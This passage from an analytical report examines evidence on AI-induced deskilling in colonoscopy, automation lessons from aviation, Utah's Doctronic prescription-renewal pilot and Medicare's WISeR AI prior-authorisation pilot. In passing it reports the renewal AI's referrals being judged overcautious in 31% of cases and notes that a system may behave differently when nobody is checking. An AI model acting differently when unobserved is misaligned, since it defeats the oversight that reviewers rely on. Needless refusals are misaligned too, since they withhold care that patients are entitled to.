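If the waiting-list patients had fewer adenomas, and this alone lowered unaided detection to 22.4%, AI's usual 20% lift would bring detection on AI days to 26.9%, close to the 25.3% the centres recorded. Deskilling would produce much the same pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need similar centres that never installed the software, and the study had none.

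The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be chance. The five women account for nearly two-thirds of the overall drop, so it is risky to generalise to endoscopists elsewhere. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they were highest to begin with, as would happen if those initial rates were partly luck. But such luck does not easily explain why rates fell at all four centres.

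Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. The study's numbers support him. The analysis included 734 AI-assisted colonoscopies, about 39 per doctor, and the number of unaided ones fell only from 795 to 648. It's hard to believe that a doctor who had done 2,000 colonoscopies forgot what an adenoma looks like after a few dozen assisted ones, while still doing nearly as many unaided. If AI did cause the fall in detection, it more likely changed how the doctors searched.

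### Evidence from Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre had installed AI in half of its rooms, so its doctors kept working both with and without it. Their unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. Over three years, doctors could have improved for other reasons, which might hide some harm from AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software.

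*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the same journal, points out that in the Japanese data, doctors without AI found more large adenomas and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter attributes this to the AI's boxes drawing attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. That is possible, but an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a tiny polyp. The researchers also tried to match the patients but did not randomise them, so those examined without AI may have been sicker.

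The most direct challenge came in June 2026 from *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), in which 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The table compares the two studies, which used different measures. The Polish figures are adenoma detection rates, while the Norwegian figures are the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

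| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The experienced Norwegian doctors hardly changed. The inexperienced ones improved while they had AI, but after it was removed they performed about as well as at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, appearing while doctors alternate between working with and without AI and fading once the AI is gone. That would reconcile the Norwegian results with the Polish ones, but not with those from Japan, where doctors alternated for three years.

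The Norwegian trial does not rule out the Polish result either. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a drop from 28.3% to about 23%. It also counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it would have missed a decline in spotting the smallest adenomas. Together, the three studies give weak evidence of a short-term drop in detection among some doctors who switch between working with and without AI, and little evidence of lasting damage.

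### Decay, attention and learning

"Deskilling" covers at least three processes, and each would produce a different pattern of results. The simplest is decay, in which people get worse at something because they stop doing it. Decay should get worse the longer someone goes without practice, and reversing it should take retraining. The Polish doctors had barely stopped practising, so decay is a poor explanation for their results.

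Attention can shift much faster. A doctor who expects a box to appear around each polyp may search less actively, and may keep that habit in the next colonoscopy without AI. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, cited by both Budzyń's and Pedersen's teams, endoscopists' eyes moved less over the screen when they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected computer support. A change of habit could appear within weeks and disappear once the AI is gone, which fits both the Polish fall and the Norwegian results. None of the three colonoscopy studies tracked where the doctors looked, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

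Newcomers may never acquire the skill in the first place. A before-and-after study would miss this harm because no individual's skill would decline. Detecting it would require comparing people trained with AI to people trained without it.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin made such a comparison in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised experiment from the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete coding tasks with a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance, so they learned less for little or no gain in speed.

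Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write or debug the code for them generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about code it had written, scored 65% or more. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these habits, so the more curious programmers might have scored well anyway. The experiment also covered only a single session with a chat assistant, which is weak evidence about the effects of a year on the job. But the gap was widest on questions about debugging, the ability a programmer needs to catch the AI's errors. People who learn this way may become reviewers who overturn few wrong answers, which means a low *d* in the review formula for benefit claims.

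The evidence from trainee endoscopists is more encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally, though the study covered only six doctors. A box around a polyp might teach a beginner what to look for, especially with a supervisor in the room. In Norway, though, the inexperienced doctors' gain did not clearly persist when they worked without the AI. Their AI-assisted results rose by nearly eight points, which a hospital tracking only those results might have taken as a sign of learning.

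People also can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) compares occupations more and less exposed to AI, using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm, but software companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which could explain part of the fall. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations, so the American pattern may not be general.

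If AI is behind the American decline, individual firms have little reason to correct it. A firm that pays to train a junior can lose that person to a competitor once they become an expert. Each firm might sensibly leave the training to others, and the shortage of experienced staff would appear only years later. Colonoscopy is better protected than office work because a hospital still needs a trained doctor to handle the instrument.

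### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why automation could make human skill more important and harder to maintain. Her paper, *Ironies of Automation*, dealt with process plants and flight decks. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate what they can, which leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.
2. Machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, so the operator who takes over needs more skill than the routine job required.
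3. Skill depends on practice. Physical skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often and see the results.
4. Automation removes the routine work that used to provide this practice.
5. Monitoring is no substitute, because people can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens.

Operators will therefore be least prepared when they are most needed. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators get the fewest chances to intervene. She also warned that the first generation of supervisors had learned by doing the job by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

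The argument is strongest where someone must take over within seconds. A caseworker whose software fails can open the policy manual, ask a colleague or leave the claim until tomorrow, so faded knowledge does less harm. The second premise also doesn't always hold for AI, which sometimes fails on cases that any competent person would find easy. Reviewers could then catch the error with ordinary skill, provided they were still looking. Colonoscopy falls somewhere between an emergency takeover and a caseworker's claim. The doctor can't pause for a week with the patient on the table, but has kept doing the procedure and needs to resume only one part of the visual search.

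### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots have worked with extensive automation for decades, so they offer a longer record than any group of doctors. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

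The study tested sixteen pilots only once, so it can't show how good they had been years earlier. Hand-flying skill may also be less durable than the study implies. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found that long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew a manual approach less precisely than short-haul pilots. Casner's distinction still matters for public institutions because nearly all the work they delegate to AI is of the second kind. A judge or a benefits adjudicator has to judge what is going on and decide what to do next, and does nothing equivalent to hand-flying.

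The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how the two kinds of skill can fail together. Over the Atlantic at night, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The sensors recovered within about a minute, but by then the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up and was stalling the aircraft. The crew never recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

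Aviation regulators have responded by encouraging pilots to practise flying by hand. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned in a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, that continuous use of automated flight systems could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency gave similar advice the same year. Neither agency made this binding, and airlines also use simulators because routine hand-flying can't reproduce an emergency. Few hospitals or benefit offices have anything comparable for the judgements they are beginning to delegate to AI.

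### When a skill can safely go

People have given up many skills without regret. Few accountants, for example, could do a year's books with pen and paper. In a letter replying to the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". If software reliably finds polyps, a doctor can put more effort into exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They argue that this reallocation becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when AI is unavailable, working poorly or misleading.

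For colonoscopy, simple arithmetic shows when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose AI raises detection by *g* points above what doctors achieved before they had it, and lowers their unaided detection by *h* points. If AI is running in a share *a* of procedures, patients gain on average when

*a* × *g* > (1 − *a*) × *h*

Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of randomised trials that found an average gain of 8.1 points. If that is *g* and their own six-point fall is *h*, AI needs to be running in only about 43% of procedures for the gains to offset the losses. A hospital that used it almost always could accept the deskilling. But if the Polish figures show AI's true effect, *g* is −3.1, and patients are worse off even if the software never fails. How much doctors lose without AI therefore matters less than whether they perform better with it than they did before it was introduced. Trials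 can't establish whether they do if exposure to AI has weakened the control groups.

The first condition for letting a skill go is therefore that the system taking over does the whole task reliably. Detection software does not yet meet this condition, because it does little to help doctors find serrated lesions and can mark only what the camera shows. In a letter published beside that of van de Sande and colleagues, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that current devices do not warn doctors who have left part of the bowel unexposed or withdrawn the camera too quickly.

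An institution also needs a fallback that works without the lost skill, such as a second system, trained staff elsewhere or the option of waiting. A clinic can postpone a routine colonoscopy if the software is down, but not one for a patient who is bleeding. A second system may fail along with the first if both rely on the same network or supplier. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning seemed sufficient, and brought the subject back in 2015 because an enemy could jam or hack the satellites. An institution can test its fallback by running without the AI for a while.

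Finally, some people, though not necessarily everyone who uses the system, must still be able to judge its output. A hospital could keep a small group of doctors who regularly work without AI and check a sample of everyone's recordings. But the group must get ordinary cases as well as difficult ones, or its members will lose their sense of what normal looks like. It also needs new members, so the hospital must keep training people in a skill that most of its staff no longer use.

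Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The Polish centres already had such practice. Their doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, and detection in those procedures still fell. If AI caused the fall, unaided practice alone was not enough to prevent it. The researchers collected the figures only after the three months were over, so the doctors could not have used them to notice that they were finding fewer adenomas.

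## Prescription renewals in Utah: removing the doctor in stages

Utah has agreed a schedule for withdrawing the doctor from a routine medical decision, whether a patient should keep taking a drug. When an American prescription runs out of refills, the patient usually needs a clinician to authorise more. In January 2026 the state announced that an AI system made by Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, would take over some of these renewals. State law reserves the task for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can temporarily waive such rules for companies testing AI.

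In October 2026, a doctor still had to approve every AI renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Early coverage, such as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, described the AI as working "without physician involvement", but that was the plan for later stages.

### What the agreement hands over

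The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's system to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug or change a dose. Although it is titled a draft, the state and the company signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. It lists 192 drugs, including blood pressure pills, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

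A renewal proceeds as follows:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The system checks Surescripts, a national record of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.
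4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. The system applies clinical guidelines. It refers the case to a Utah-licensed doctor if the answers conflict, the case is complex or something looks unsafe. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.
6. Otherwise it sends the renewal to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. The pharmacist can still refer it to a doctor.

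For the cases it approves, the system therefore gathers the facts, analyses them, decides and acts. It can approve a renewal alone, but it must refer cases to a person when it has clinical doubts. This would be cautious in a benefits office, where a wrong refusal usually does the most harm. Wrong refusals are also the concern with Medicare's WISeR pilot, which uses AI to review treatment requests. But in prescription renewals, a wrong approval can injure someone.

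The agreement withdraws the doctor in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Other accounts describe the stages differently. Becker's Hospital Review gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample. The state has also said Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving on. The agreement lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

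### Who answers for a bad renewal

Patients harmed by the system can still sue Doctronic. But the state's licensing division has agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, if they had no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, a prescription could name a doctor who never reviewed it and whom the division would not discipline for it.

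Doctronic's terms of service went further, saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Becker's Hospital Review reports a fee of $4 per renewal, so a patient who used no other Doctronic service could have recovered at most $200. In May 2026 the Office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, lists changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements. The company also has malpractice insurance for the AI. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar who sits on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, has called the contract murky on this point.

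### What 250 clean cases would prove

Imagine that doctors check *n* renewals and find nothing wrong. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 250 clean cases the bound is 1.2%, or up to 12,000 errors in a million renewals. The true rate could be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to establish that. If there were no errors among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the bound would fall to 0.24%, or 2,400 in a million. It would take about 30,000 clean cases to be confident that errors occur in fewer than one renewal in 10,000.

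Whether 1.2% is tolerable depends on the kind of error. Renewing an antihistamine for someone whose hay fever has gone wastes a few dollars, while renewing a blood thinner for someone who has started to bleed could kill them. The bound covers all the drugs together, so it can be low even when few renewals of the dangerous ones have been checked. Five of the 192 are anticoagulants or antiplatelet drugs, which reduce clotting. If requests were spread evenly over the list, only about seven of the first 250 patients would ask for one of these. Seven cases without an error are still compatible with an error rate as high as 35%. A threshold of 250 per class, as Becker's Hospital Review described, would lower that bound to 1.2%.

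The bound also holds only if the reviewers spot every error. If they catch only a share *d*, as in the review formula for benefit claims, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*). For reviewers who catch half the errors, it would be 2.4% after 250 cases in which they found none. The calculation also depends on the system behaving the same way when nobody is checking, which is not guaranteed for every AI system.

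In phase three, reviews would continue to add evidence. If Doctronic handled 10,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would cover 6,000 cases in a year, and finding no errors in them would lower the upper bound on the error rate to 0.05%. But a small sample is slow to reveal a new fault. If a software update caused 10 bad renewals in one month, a 5% sample would miss all 10 about 60% of the time. The state could find serious faults sooner, with the same amount of doctors' time, by reviewing more renewals of blood thinners and fewer of vitamins.

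### Five months of results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, so the results are close to figures reported by the company itself, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The state has begun an independent review.

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. Doctors considered 69% of the referrals justified and 31% overcautious.

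The 97% figure is generous because the second doctor reviewed just the cases the first had objected to, which could only raise the agreement rate. A second opinion on the other 91% might have lowered it. The state's slides report that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which is a fairer comparison. Even so, neither doctor accepted about 3% of the recommended renewals, or 30,000 in a million. Many of those patients may only have needed a blood test.

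The 3/*n* rule applies only when no events have been observed, so it can't be used for disagreements, but it could be used for serious harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. But doctors approved every one of those renewals, so the record reflects the combined performance of the AI and the doctors. Phase two would provide the first evidence of what happens when the AI acts before a doctor reviews the renewal.

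Agreement with a doctor also doesn't prove that the AI was right, because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient has developed kidney disease and the AI doesn't collect that information, both the AI and the doctor may approve the drug, which raises the agreement rate. The Office's memorandum lists facts that a full medical record may contain but Surescripts does not, including laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and a hospital's note that it stopped the drug. Doctronic says that in its own study of 500 urgent-care cases, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. That study has the same problem, and its cases were not renewals.

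In breast screening, cancer registries eventually reveal many of the errors that both readers made. Utah has little such feedback on outcomes. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who has a stroke is unlikely to report it to the chatbot. Utah would learn more by linking renewals to hospital admissions and comparing these patients with similar ones who renewed in the usual way.

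Outside security testers have also reported to the state that they found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation. The Office considers harm to typical users unlikely and says the system has hard stops against dispensing controlled substances. Cases handled without error don't show that the system can resist manipulation, because an attacker looks for the cases in which it fails.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because it was often overcautious. Patients would wait less, but the tuned system would no longer be the one the doctors had checked. Mello has warned of such "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a product after approval with less scrutiny than it first received. The Office welcomes caution in a new system and says it is not rushing to make this one less cautious.

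### What a doctor might notice

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They also argued that every refill calls for a fresh clinical assessment, without which a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In June, the American College of Physicians (ACP) also objected to AI approving renewals without a doctor's review at the time, because a renewal request can lead to the discovery that a condition has worsened. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash that may be a side effect.

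The agreement requires the chatbot to screen for side effects, which it can do by asking about symptoms such as headaches and rashes. But it can't detect a change that the patient doesn't feel. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, and a critic quoted in Drug Topics (2026) observed that the system can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a common drug for the condition.

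The state refused to suspend the pilot. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. The pilot's oversight board has five members, all AI specialists and none of them doctors, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The Office has since set up a joint working group with the licensing board.

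Lapsed prescriptions harm patients too. The Office's memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Lapsed renewals can account for only some of these deaths. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription, including its cost. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a new patient can wait weeks or months for an appointment.

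The Office also doubts that ordinary renewals involve much reassessment. A covering doctor often takes only a limited look at each request in a queue, and pharmacists in most states can extend a prescription in some circumstances from the dispensing record alone. But the Office concedes that a pharmacist at least meets the patient, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness.

Much therefore depends on what Doctronic's patients would otherwise have done. Someone who would have run out of blood pressure pills is probably better off with an AI renewal, while someone who would have seen a doctor loses the doctor's check. If a lapse and a wrong renewal did equal harm, the scheme would be worthwhile even at a 1.2% error rate, as long as it prevented lapses for more than 12 users in 1,000. The Office does not yet know whether it does, because it has no robust evidence of benefit and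 acknowledges that it can't tell how the people who choose the service differ from other patients.

In May the Office recommended a compromise: Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, without requiring either. It also proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. For three blood thinners, it wanted questions about bleeding at each refill, a doctor's visit at about 90 days, and current laboratory results on file for later reviews. The request for laboratory results is hard to reconcile with the Office's assurance that the list already excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. The state's slides list one drug as removed, but HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two.

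### Copies before the first test is over

Utah approved other pilots while Doctronic was still in phase one. By April 2026 it had a second agreement on renewals, with Legion Health. In October it announced three more pilots, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for pelvic floor disorders, and Nolla Health will prescribe acne treatments.

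Nolla's system goes further than Doctronic's because it can start a new treatment, but it covers only eight topical medicines, such as creams and gels. Doctors will check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, review the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they are issued, and then check at least 10% each month. Even if the first 100 cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, though the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla met with the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

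Doctronic's founders have discussed the idea with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri. The federal Food and Drug Administration, which oversees AI that directly affects medical care, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah has asked its licensing board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals.

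## Medicare's WISeR pilot: AI review of treatment requests

Utah's pilot lets an AI system approve something a doctor would normally decide. In WISeR, a federal pilot that began the same month, technology companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for treatment a doctor has recommended. Medicare pays these companies a share of what it saves when it doesn't pay for a requested treatment, so they earn nothing from approvals.

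Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 or over and for younger people with long-term disabilities. It covers 70 million people, according to KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity*. Some are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. These insurers routinely require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get approval before giving a treatment for the insurer to cover it. Traditional Medicare has rarely required this, as KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) explains.

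The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. It began on 1 January 2026 in six states and will run until the end of 2031. It covers 13 services according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, or 41 by a finer count in Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The services include steroid injections into the spine for back pain, nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. Each state has its own vendor: Zyter in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Cohere Health in Texas and Virtix Health in Washington.

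### The path of a request

GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes three routes a doctor can take:

1. Send the request and the patient's records to the vendor.
2. Send them to the contractor that normally handles Medicare claims in the region, which passes them to the vendor.
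3. Treat the patient first and submit a claim, which the vendor reviews before Medicare pays.

The third route makes prior authorisation formally optional. But a doctor who takes that route may wait weeks or months for a decision, and if the vendor says no, the doctor or the patient has to bear the cost.

The vendor compares the request with Medicare's existing coverage rules, which the pilot doesn't change. Software may approve a request by itself, but CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every denial. This arrangement resembles Utah's rule for renewals but suits Medicare better, because wrong denials of treatment usually do more harm than wrong approvals. A wrong approval can sometimes do more harm, as when an unnecessary operation injures the patient.

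After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the vendor. The doctor can also provide the treatment and bill for it. The regional contractor will then refuse the claim, and the doctor or patient can use Medicare's formal appeals process only after that refusal. Someone who can't risk the bill therefore has to rely on resubmission.

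It is unclear how much the AI contributes to denials. Cohere says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. But software that only approves requests still selects the ones a clinician will consider denying. A clinician who knows that the software did not approve a request may start out suspicious of it. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* say that busy clinicians are prone to automation bias.

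### Medicare's case for the pilot

Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors and hospitals earn more by doing more. CMS cites an estimate that about 25% of American health spending is wasteful. It also cites a much narrower estimate, from Congress's Medicare advisers, that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Even the higher number is only a little over 1% of what traditional Medicare now pays out, by KFF's 2026 figures. But fraud and harm to patients are also part of the case for the pilot. CMS points to a 2019 study that linked treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

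The most striking example is spending on skin substitutes, which rose by nearly 700% in two years, according to a warning from the health department's inspector general reported by CBS News. The number of patients with chronic wounds is very unlikely to have grown nearly that fast.

Prior authorisation may not be the best remedy for such a rise, however, because it tests whether a patient needs a treatment, not whether the price is reasonable. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that KFF, a health policy research organisation, found the pilot's savings come largely from one treatment whose makers had inflated its cost. Medicare has separately changed how it pays for skin substitutes, and a lower price saves money without anyone having to read a patient's records.

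CMS had good evidence that prior authorisation can reduce spending. In an earlier programme for certain outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, half-yearly spending fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million four years later. When Medicare required approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, an evaluation found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths. But in both programmes, the requests were handled by Medicare's regular contractors, who don't earn a share of savings. The results therefore support prior authorisation but can't show whether it is safe to pay reviewers a share of the savings.

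The evidence for using AI was thinner, and CMS called it "nascent". One insurer, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, reported that an AI tool let it process 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time, but that figure doesn't show whether the decisions were correct. CMS limited the risk by choosing mostly non-emergency services that already had written coverage rules. It chose some of them partly because they would be easier to automate.

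### The first three months

When it announced the pilot, CMS (2025) promised an "improved and expedited" process. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) accompanied the release of the first batch in September, about 1,000 pages of contracts, status reports and complaints. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) accompanied more than 800 further pages in October. The records also include estimates by Medicare's Office of the Actuary of the pilot's potential impact.

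CMS says vendors should answer within 72 hours. According to EFF, internal reports from the early months show that many requests took longer, and one went unanswered for 83 days. In a survey, 16 Washington hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that once took about two weeks to complete. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher whom CBS News interviewed, drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection. On one trip, he learned that he now needed approval and had to return about a month later.

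Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS would not delay the start, so the company said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Even so, in feedback collected in March, an Ohio doctor described cases that had waited more than a month and a half for the tracking number Medicare attaches to a decision. Some patients may therefore have waited for prior authorisation even though no one was checking whether they needed the treatment.

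CMS intervened by writing to four of the six vendors between January and March, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

| Vendor | CMS's complaint | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey (6 February) | 459 cases still lacked a decision letter, some after 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio (20 February) | Its portal had missed an extended deadline of 5 February | No written reply in the release |
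| Zyter, Arizona (27 February) | It had sent no decision letters to providers or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said the clinical reviews were unaffected |
| Virtix, Washington (17 March) | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | No written reply in the release |

CMS threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer. It also ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing its turnaround times, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

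The records on denials are harder to interpret. Two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. In Texas, officials estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first try. A vendor may deny a request because a form is missing, the treatment is unnecessary or the vendor made a mistake, and these figures don't separate the three. Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* quotes doctors at the University of Washington who say the pilot has denied their patients appropriate treatment. Their accounts are credible but don't show how common such denials are.

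A total of 20,000 denials does not prove that clinicians merely signed off on the software's decisions. At ten minutes each, reviewing that many denials would take about 3,300 hours, or six to seven people working full-time for three months. The companies could have managed this. Better evidence would be how long clinicians spent on each case and how often they approved a request that the software had declined to approve. An independent clinician could also review a sample of the denials without knowing the vendor's decisions.

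### Fewer treatments, for unknown reasons

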